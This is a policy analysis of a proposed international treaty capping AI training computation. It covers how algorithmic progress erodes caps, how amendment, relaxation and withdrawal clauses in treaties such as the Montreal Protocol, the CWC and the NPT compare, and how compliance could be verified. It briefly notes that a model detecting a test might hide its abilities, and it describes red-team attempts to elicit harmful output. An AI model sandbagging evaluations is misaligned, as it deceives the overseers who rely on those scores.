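Old models can improve as well. Epoch AI lists techniques applied after pre-training, each of which usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training computation would have. The MIRI draft limits further training of models that predate the treaty, but its definition of restricted training methods excludes techniques that do not change the model itself, such as better prompting. A government could repeatedly lower the cap on new training runs while people steadily found ways to get better results from a 2025 model.

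Distributed training creates a different problem by hiding the computation a run needs rather than reducing it. A developer could split one large run across many small clusters, each legal on its own. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

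Sudden inventions are even harder to plan for. The formula assumes steady progress, but Ho's 2024 study estimated that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress at once. A similar invention under a treaty might make the cap badly wrong before anyone noticed. An entirely new approach to AI that needed little computation could make compute limits useless at any level.

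### When the limit is too strict

A cap can also be too strict from the start. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold of 10²⁴ the most cautious option but says it may burden developers unnecessarily. The burden is heavier under a ban than under a reporting rule, because a ban also stops developers from building harmless models above the cap.

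Suppose better testing shows that, with the methods available when the treaty was signed, serious danger began only at 10²⁵ operations. The cap of 10²⁴ was therefore ten times too strict at signing. But if the testing took a year and g was 6, the danger level has since fallen to about 1.7 × 10²⁴, and the parties should raise the cap by only two thirds. After about 15 months the original cap would happen to be right, and from then on it would be too high. Anyone who proposes a higher limit because of new safety evidence therefore has to show which year's methods the evidence applies to.

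Regulators could also overcorrect. Epoch AI calculates that Gundlach's results imply a g of about 2.2 at 10²³ operations. If officials cut the cap on the assumption that g was 6, the cap would be about seven times stricter than necessary after two years. Even if the cap held capability constant, the danger could change, because a society with better defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases could tolerate more capable models.

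### Restricting the research

MIRI's main remedy is to slow the progress. If research restrictions brought g down to 1, the cap would never need to fall. Even partly effective restrictions would help, since reducing g from 6 to 2 would allow 6.6 years instead of 2.6 before the cap had to fall to 10²².

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) agrees that a cap alone would not pause AI development, even if it were below the size of today's training runs. Barnett expects governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

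The main objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Chips are bulky and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, but a researcher can have an idea anywhere. Barnett proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. However, researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government with a classified AI programme would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see it. A government without such a programme would find it hard to prove that it had none.

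In MIRI's favour, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so rivals might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret project. That advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the research. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can confiscate chips but cannot make people forget a method. If research were kept secret, officials who saw only the published work would also underestimate g and miscalculate the cap.

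### Limiting capability instead

A treaty could ban dangerous abilities directly, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose. It would then not depend on a number that becomes outdated, but inspectors would still need a test to decide whether a given model had a banned ability.

Limits based on test scores also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which a benchmark cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A treaty that banned models above a certain score would have to replace its test about as often as another treaty would have to revise its cap. Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by linking old and new tests on a single scale, but the scale is not yet precise enough to trigger a legal ban. In simulations, their method usually took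 two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time when the pace had not changed. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

Tests may also miss the ability that matters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk from an advanced system. A model that detected it was being tested might also hide its abilities, and officials would then take the low score as evidence of safety.

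The most serious weakness of capability tests as the basis for a ban on superintelligence is that officials can only test a model after a developer has at least partly trained it. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and that other governments could not be sure its owner had deleted every copy. A compute limit is cruder but applies earlier, so capability tests are better suited to showing where that limit should be.

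### Numbers that a regulator can revise

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". The model's developer must then assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can revise the figure as technology changes without sending the whole Act back to the legislature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the threshold as static, since training computation for frontier models has doubled about every six months. As training runs grow, more models cross 10²⁵, including some that are no longer exceptional. As methods improve, models with serious abilities can also stay below it. The same threshold can therefore be too strict for some models and too weak for others, and raising or lowering it makes one of these errors worse. These errors matter less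 under the Act than they would under a treaty ban, because a developer wrongly caught by the threshold has extra duties but may still train the model.

The power to revise a cap helps only if officials use it often enough. A cap left unchanged for three years would be 27 times too permissive at g = 3 and 216 times at g = 6. With annual revision, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, the error would grow to a factor of 3 or 6 before each correction, or 60 at g = 60. Revising every two months would keep it to a factor of about 2 even at g = 60. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a regular expert panel and regulators who can act quickly on its advice. A conference of governments could not realistically meet six times a year to renegotiate a number, so a technical body would have to make the revisions.

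Such a body would also need reliable figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU relies on developers to report their own training computation and has no independent technical way to check it. Developers can keep a model's reported computation under the threshold by using distillation or by splitting a run across reporting boundaries. Under a treaty that placed inspectors in data centres, the inspectors would have better information, at least about the clusters they knew of.

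Negotiators could reduce the number of decisions by writing the formula into the treaty, so that the cap fell by a set factor each year unless the parties agreed otherwise. They would have to agree on g, but the evidence for any particular value is poor, and too high a value would make the cap needlessly strict. However, a falling cap would make the veto in the MIRI draft less dangerous, because a deadlock between the two governments would no longer weaken the restrictions every year.

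## How existing treaties have been changed as science advanced

The treaties on the ozone layer and chemical weapons have procedures for keeping up with science, but even a simple change takes about a year. A technical body that revised a computing limit every two months would work much faster than any counterpart under those treaties. Governments have hardly ever amended several other treaties on dangerous technology, and have instead adapted them by other means or left them alone.

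### The default rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets the general rules for amending treaties. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. The original text still governs relations between those states and any party that does not accept the amendment.

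Article 41 also lets some of the parties change a treaty only among themselves, which lawyers call a modification. They may do so if the treaty does not forbid it and the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, a scholarly commentary, notes that the distinction between amendment and modification is hard to apply in practice.

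Suppose five countries banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and four of them later accepted an amendment lowering the limit to 10²³. Companies in the fifth country could lawfully keep training up to the old limit. If that country was one of the few able to train dangerous models, the amendment would achieve very little.

These rules apply only where a treaty has none of its own, so drafters can replace them. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

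### How states write their own procedures

*Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) covers 691 environmental agreements, each between three or more states, signed between 1857 and 2015. Nearly half, 335, had their own amendment rules. Many treaties had one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes, which gave 491 procedures in all. For each procedure, the paper records how the parties adopt a change, what brings it into force and whom it then binds. It identifies 52 combinations of these features and sorts nearly all the procedures into four types.

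| Type | What a reluctant state can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Block the change for everyone | 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Block adoption, or let the change pass and stay out of it | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | Stay out of a change that the majority adopts | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | Accept the majority's change or leave the treaty | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

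Treaties with their own amendment procedure averaged 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for treaties without one. The procedures may not have caused the amendments, because states that expect to revise a treaty have more reason to include a procedure for it. Similarly, the figure for Soft Majority is high partly because drafters often use that type of procedure for annexes, which hold the lists and numbers most likely to need revision.

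Letting states stay out of amendments also means that different parties follow different rules. The parties to the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts long-lasting pollutants, had added 20 substances to the original 12. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have a Hard Veto, which Bélanger and Morin attribute to strong states' reluctance to let others change their obligations. Treaties that include China tend to have a Soft Majority. But China mostly joins large worldwide agreements, where that type is common, so its record is weak evidence of what it would demand in an AI treaty with the United States.

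Only 16 of the 491 amendment procedures could bind a state to an amendment it had rejected, for as long as it stayed in the treaty. Most of these cover minor matters or exempt the states with the most at stake. A few would allow important changes, but the parties have never amended those treaties.

### Adjustments and amendments in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its *Article 2*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, lets the parties adjust the limits on a substance the protocol already covers, and such an adjustment can bind a reluctant state. The parties need an amendment to cover a new substance.

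An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol must be based on the protocol's regular scientific assessments, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. If the parties try to reach consensus and fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect six months after the official notification unless the parties choose another date.

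An amendment to the Montreal Protocol binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their meetings in 1990, 1992 and 1997. Each time, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the adjustments took effect the following year and the amendment a year after that. The four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999 did not bind every party until 2014.

Adjustments turned a required reduction in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, into a ban by changing figures and dates. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

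The same procedure can loosen a limit. In November 2018 the parties met in Quito and adjusted the controls on HCFCs, chemicals that many manufacturers had used in place of CFCs. Developed countries were due to phase out HCFCs in 2020, with an exception for servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The adjustment added exceptions for existing fire-protection equipment, the manufacture of rocket engines and the treatment of burns. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) notified the parties on 21 December, and the change took effect for all of them on 21 June 2019.

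UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties agreed on them by consensus, without needing the two-thirds vote. The voting rule could still have influenced the outcome. Bélanger and Morin note that negotiators who seek consensus also work out how a vote would go, so a state that expects to lose has a reason to compromise.

The Kigali Amendment took much longer. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of replacements, which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties discussed HFCs for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment. They adopted it on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. By 7 November 2025, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), 169 parties had accepted it, so nearly thirty had not.

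An AI treaty could run into the same division. Lowering a cap on training computation would be like an adjustment. If the treaty covered only training, extending it to the computation used to run finished models would be more like the Kigali Amendment. Drafters could avoid some of that delay by covering both from the start, with a very loose limit on anything that did not yet seem dangerous. The technical body could later tighten that limit without extending the treaty to a new activity.

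### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. Those lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection.

In March 2018, somebody attacked Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited using Novichok agents as weapons, but they were not on its schedules (Arms Control Today, 2019). Listing them would let inspectors check declared stocks and production.

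The convention's *Article XV Amendments* makes the main text very hard to change. Only a special conference can consider an amendment, and a third of the parties must request one. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment. It then binds all parties, even those that abstained.

Changes to the schedules follow an easier route, which also covers technical and administrative changes to most of the other annexes. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands. An objection delays the decision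 until the next conference of all the parties, but one state cannot block a change there, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after notification, unless the Council or the conference sets a different period.

The Novichok case went through every stage of this procedure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of agents on 16 October 2018. OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Arms Control Today (2019) reports that Russia objected in April, calling the proposal scientifically substandard.

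Russia made its own proposal. The Russian Federation (2019) complained that the three countries had covered only two families of agents, although it had sent the OPCW more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Without the objection, they could have taken effect about eight months earlier.

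According to China Daily's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019), the parties had never changed the schedules before. Soviet chemists had developed Novichok agents before the convention entered into force, so for more than twenty years the schedules omitted a known type of nerve agent. The procedure for changing the schedules was easy, but a government had to decide to start it.

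Secrecy may have contributed to the delay, because adding a chemical to a public schedule publishes its structure. Regulators who listed dangerous AI training methods would have a similar problem, since a precise list would reveal which methods work, whereas a cap on computation would not.

### Verification rules in the Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, so it has no size limit that could become outdated. An AI treaty could not copy this, because a complete ban on training would also stop the training of harmless AI models, which happens all the time.

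The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The procedures for changing the treaty, set out in Article VII, therefore haven't been usable, but they indicate what governments were willing to accept.

The Federation of American Scientists hosts a paragraph-by-paragraph explanation of the article. The parties can use a simplified procedure, almost identical to the one for chemical schedules, to change the rules for the network of monitoring stations, the international data centre and confidence-building measures. The rules for on-site inspection can change only by amendment. A single state can block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and then failing to ratify it.

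Negotiators thus made it fairly easy to improve remote sensors and very hard to change what foreign inspectors may do on a country's territory. The MIRI draft goes further and allows technical changes to every verification method. Governments might accept that for power measurements or chip-tracking devices, but they would probably want firmer control over rules that let inspectors examine a company's code.

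### Treaties that governments left as written

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970, and its parties have never amended it. An amendment would need the support of a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it.

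The treaty's drafters had not agreed on how long it should last, so they required the parties to meet after 25 years and choose, by majority, between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. They also agreed to strengthen the treaty's reviews and adopted a set of disarmament principles that called for a test ban treaty by the end of 1996. No parliament had to ratify the extension, because the treaty had authorised it.

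Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise schedule a decision instead of relying on the parties to start an amendment. But weaker parties could lose leverage once the decision is made, as happened under the NPT. Before 1995, the states without nuclear weapons could use the coming decision on the treaty's extension to press the nuclear powers for disarmament. Afterwards they had only the review conferences, and those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

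The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections but leaves the details to separate agreements, so the IAEA can improve its methods without amending the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite regular inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model for an additional agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access. It cannot force states to accept such an agreement. About 140 have brought one into force, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, have not.

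The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is outdated but has proved impossible to replace. It covers only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested theirs later, so they can belong to the treaty only as states without nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This definition was broad enough that the parties did not need to amend the text when genetic engineering became practical. They review the treaty about every five years, and at the 1986 review they declared that the ban applied to artificially created agents as well as natural ones.

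Declarations by a treaty's parties about what it means have some legal weight, because their later agreements count in interpreting it under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They are also quicker to adopt than amendments. In 1996 Iran proposed amending the Biological Weapons Convention to ban the use of biological weapons explicitly, since the text mentioned only developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and keeping them. The review conference instead declared that using them would effectively violate the existing ban.

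The parties to a treaty can clarify its obligations by declaration, but they cannot create an inspectorate that way. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The parties spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and they still have no inspectorate. A broad ban on superintelligence might remain relevant through many changes in training methods, but only inspections would show whether governments were complying.

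The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has never been amended and has no scheduled reviews. It forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Around the time it entered into force, the Soviet Union was testing a missile designed to send a warhead along an orbital path and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. The US government decided the tests did not violate the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty forbids any nation to claim territory in space but does not mention mining, so some parties have written their own interpretations. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, in which they affirmed that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim. Other countries have since signed, while Russia has criticised the American approach. If an AI treaty had an outdated definition and no way to settle its meaning, the United States and China could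 each adopt the reading that suited their own companies.

### Applying these procedures to AI

The most obvious problem is that revising a treaty can take too long. The table shows how many times too high a cap on computation would become if revising it took as long as these earlier treaty changes. As before, g is the factor by which better methods reduce the required computation each year.

| Procedure | Time taken | Excess if g = 3 | Excess if g = 10 |
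|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedule, no objection | About 360 days from proposal | 3 times | 10 times |
| Montreal adjustment (Quito) | At least 13 months from proposal | 3.5 times | 13 times |
| Chemical schedule (Novichok) | 600 days from proposal | 6 times | 44 times |
| Montreal amendment (Kigali) | 26 months from adoption | 11 times | 160 times |

Some of the delay is avoidable, since both the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow an earlier starting date. Manufacturers need time to replace a refrigerant, but an AI company can cancel a planned training run immediately. There is also precedent for acting before the evidence is complete, since the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs lets a UN commission require governments to control a new substance provisionally while experts assess it. The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency change works similarly.

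Letting states opt out of changes would work badly in an AI treaty, although the survey found this option in the treaties that parties amend most often. When Australia declines to restrict a pollutant, the other parties' restrictions still reduce total pollution. If the United States or China declined a lower limit on AI training, its companies could build the system that the limit was meant to prevent, and its rival would then be unlikely to keep to the limit. Because so few countries are at the frontier of AI, an opt-out by one of them would have almost the same effect as a veto. A change to an AI limit would therefore need to bind every party, as adjustments under the Montreal Protocol do.

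The Montreal Protocol probably makes revising an AI treaty look easier than it would be. Countries that accepted a faster phase-out of CFCs gave up chemicals for which industry was developing substitutes, but a government that accepted a stricter limit on AI might believe it was giving up a military advantage. It would then be much less willing to let other countries outvote it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A majority of its parties can adopt amendments that bind all of them, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each received a veto. Bélanger and Morin note that these were the only parties able to carry out the prohibited tests. In 1991 other parties tried to use the amendment procedure to extend the ban to underground tests, but American opposition was enough to stop them.

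The MIRI draft gives its two Council members a similar position. This makes the leading powers more likely to join, but the list of powers can become outdated, as it did in the NPT. France had tested a nuclear weapon by 1963 and China did so in 1964, and both stayed outside the Partial Test Ban Treaty. If a third country caught up in AI, the treaty's parties would have to either give it a veto or try to restrain it without one.

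The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on objections would avoid that choice, because an objection leads to a vote of all the parties. The rule would not work in a Council of two, where no majority could overrule one member's objection. It could work in a larger Council, but only if the United States and China accepted that they might be outvoted.

The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea offers a possible compromise. Bélanger and Morin report 58 amendments to it. Most of its technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Countries with larger fleets therefore have more influence, and their influence changes as fleets grow or shrink. An AI treaty could weight objections by each country's share of advanced chips, so its drafters would not have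 to name the leading powers in advance.

This would reward a government for acquiring more chips, which the treaty would presumably be meant to discourage. It would also treat the two leading powers unequally, because the United States probably has enough of the world's AI computing power to block a change alone under a 50% rule, while China does not. China would therefore have little reason to accept the formula unless it also received a veto.

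## Conditions for loosening or ending the restrictions

A treaty that governments can revise still needs a rule for when to loosen or end its restrictions. Meeting a relaxation condition loosens the restrictions for every party, while meeting a termination condition ends the treaty. Withdrawal is one state's lawful exit from a treaty that continues for the others. Suppose a hundred countries ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An advance agreement to raise the limit to 10²⁵ once a safety method had passed certain tests would be a relaxation condition. If one country gave notice and left, the limit would still bind the other ninety-nine.

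Finke points out that raising a compute limit far enough amounts to ending the treaty. Withdrawal by the United States or China could also end it in practice, because the remaining countries would have little reason to keep the ban.

### When the treaty does not provide an exit

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states end or leave a treaty as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. The MIRI draft has a withdrawal clause but no termination clause, so formally ending it would take the consent of every member, perhaps 190 states. The United States and China could avoid that by using their control of the Executive Council to amend the treaty's limits until those limits restricted nothing.

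If a treaty mentions neither termination nor withdrawal, Article 56 forbids a state to leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that may leave must give at least twelve months' notice, according to the text reproduced by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so unless every other party agreed. Arms control treaties usually permit withdrawal, so a government could argue that the parties to a superintelligence ban had assumed the same. Drafters who wanted a ban without an exit should therefore forbid withdrawal expressly.

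Article 62 covers fundamental changes of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A state can rely on such a change only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes this rule as customary law, so it would apply to the United States too. It adds that states may use the rule only in exceptional circumstances, as the International Court of Justice has confirmed.

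If researchers solved alignment ten years into a ban, a government might claim that Article 62 released it from the treaty. Its best argument would be that the parties consented to the ban because nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. But the parties would have foreseen a solution, because the ban was meant to give researchers time to find one. A solution would weaken the reason for the ban, but it would not transform the parties' obligations, because they would still have to refrain from large training runs.

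The court rejected a similar argument in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, and it cited new environmental knowledge as one of the changes that it said entitled it to leave. The judges did not accept that such developments were completely unforeseen, and noted that the treaty had clauses to account for them. The more carefully the drafters of an AI treaty provide for revision, the harder it will be for a government to use Article 62 later.

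A discovery that made AI more dangerous might have a better chance. If people could train a dangerous model on a home computer, governments that had agreed to inspect data centres would have to monitor private homes to keep the ban effective. That would be a radically different obligation, but Scher and colleagues already warn about this possibility, so a government could hardly call it unforeseen. Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, but negotiators would probably have foreseen that too. A government in that position would do better to use a withdrawal clause, if the treaty had one.

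### How four arms treaties ended

Finke reviewed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what the parties had to achieve before the treaty could end. The treaties mostly set a duration, a procedure for leaving, or both.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice | Two years | Japan's notice of December 1934 ended it for all parties at the end of 1936 |
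| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with optional five-year extensions | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |

The Washington Naval Treaty is a useful comparison for AI because it limited the size and guns of warships that its five parties had not yet built. Any party could end it without giving a reason, but not before the end of 1936, just under 15 years after signing. Finke gives this period as about 14 years in one place and 24 in another.

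The replacement treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in 1936 did include a condition for loosening its limits. It cut the largest permitted battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the cut by April 1937. Japan did not accept, so the limit went back up. Everyone could tell whether the condition had been met, because it depended on a signature and a date. An AI treaty could likewise loosen its limits if a major power refused to join. This would protect the members from falling behind, but it would also restart the race the treaty was supposed to stop.

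The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, including some types that neither side had developed. Like many arms treaties, it let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". When the United States gave notice in December 2001, President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia did not have to agree that this threat was extraordinary. The treaty had only two parties, so the withdrawal ended it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty, which it had linked to the ABM Treaty.

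START and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped when START expired, and New START did not take effect until fourteen months later, in February 2011. In 2021 the two governments extended New START for five years, and the extension took effect two days before the treaty would have lapsed (Finke incorrectly reports a month). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging American violations, although the treaty had no clause allowing suspension. An AI treaty would need a rule on suspension, because a government that kept inspectors out of its data centres while formally remaining a party would get much of the benefit of leaving.

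Finke also says the NPT requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but Article X requires three. These errors do not undermine the recommendation, which depends more on the types of clause than on their dates.

### Seven types of condition

Finke's July 2026 paper assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to limit training computation, while some country outside the agreement can still develop frontier AI to some extent. It also assumes that no government can switch off a rival's chips remotely. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

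The paper uses four criteria to judge a condition for relaxing the restrictions. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the risk, even when companies try to satisfy it in name only or opponents try to prevent anyone from satisfying it. Verifiability is how clearly the parties can tell whether the condition holds. Sovereignty is how far a state remains free to leave the treaty if its view of AI changes. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in other treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments take the risk from AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s.

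| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
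| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A treaty with no relaxation condition could still end by unanimous consent, which would be some evidence that the danger had fallen, but it might also continue long after AI had become safe. Finke rates the precedent for this option as low in the text but medium in the table. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not measure safety, and developers who expect it to expire can prepare to resume at full speed. The clause on extraordinary events is different because it releases one state and leaves the restrictions on everyone else unchanged.

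The high verifiability score for the incident condition seems too generous. Finke cites a database listing 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Fewer incidents would give the parties only weak evidence that much stronger systems were safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident deliberately. Finke also concedes that it may be unclear whether the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer caused the harm, and the parties could argue about that for years.

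Governments could also relax the restrictions once they have created a joint project to develop advanced AI. That would reduce competition between them, but the project would still have to find out when it was safe to continue. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the restrictions in place by refusing.

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke considers several tests, including mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements and a complete explanation of its outputs that people can understand. Another test would have people try to make a model produce harmful output. In the study Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within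 five days. A treaty that used such a test would have to specify how many people must try, for how long, and with what incentive.

Relaxation conditions change a treaty's limits for all parties, so they are not "reservations" in the treaty-law sense. Finke describes them as a kind of reservation, but uses the word for any provision for modifying a treaty after it enters into force. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a statement by which one state, when signing or joining, tries to exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for itself. The draft articles reproduced by AALCO specify that a reservation does not change the treaty between the other parties. The difference matters for drafting because a government could try to use a reservation to exempt itself from, say, the limits on research. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles,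 and an AI treaty would need a similar rule.

### If the parties miss Finke's deadline

Finke recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The agreement would last five years, and during that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The parties would have to accept these conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

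Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties committed to research before agreeing on limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would impose limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The proposal has no rating for accuracy, the most important criterion, because nobody can know in advance what conditions the new organisation would write.

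The weakness is that the parties must also agree on the extension. A government that wanted the restrictions to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the deadline. An agreement between the 32 NATO members and China would have 33 parties, and under a unanimity rule any one of them could do this. Finke suggests that a smaller group of states could decide instead. That would help against a minor holdout, but the group would surely include the United States and China. Whichever of them worried less about AI could refuse to accept any conditions unless they were weak.

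The compute limit would also weaken while the parties negotiated. If methods became three times more efficient each year, an unchanged limit would be 243 times too permissive after five years and about 2,200 times after seven. Most of the relaxation might therefore happen before the parties had decided whether to allow it, and without their realizing it.

The opposite default would keep the restrictions in force until the parties agreed on conditions, but then a government that wanted a permanent ban could refuse to agree. The NPT's parties faced neither problem in 1995, because their treaty let a majority choose how long to extend it and gave them no option to end it. Negotiators on AI could write provisional conditions for relaxing the restrictions into the original treaty, to take effect if the parties had not agreed on better ones by the deadline. Each government would then know before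 signing what would happen in a deadlock, and none could end the restrictions just by refusing to negotiate.

### The MIRI draft's terms and the dispute about an exit plan

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Finke's proposal requires four months, chosen because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead.

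Finke's clause lets a state leave in order to compete. Scher and colleagues instead want the twelve months to give the remaining members time to make sure that the departing state can't build dangerous AI. That state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would also remain subject to "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage or military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

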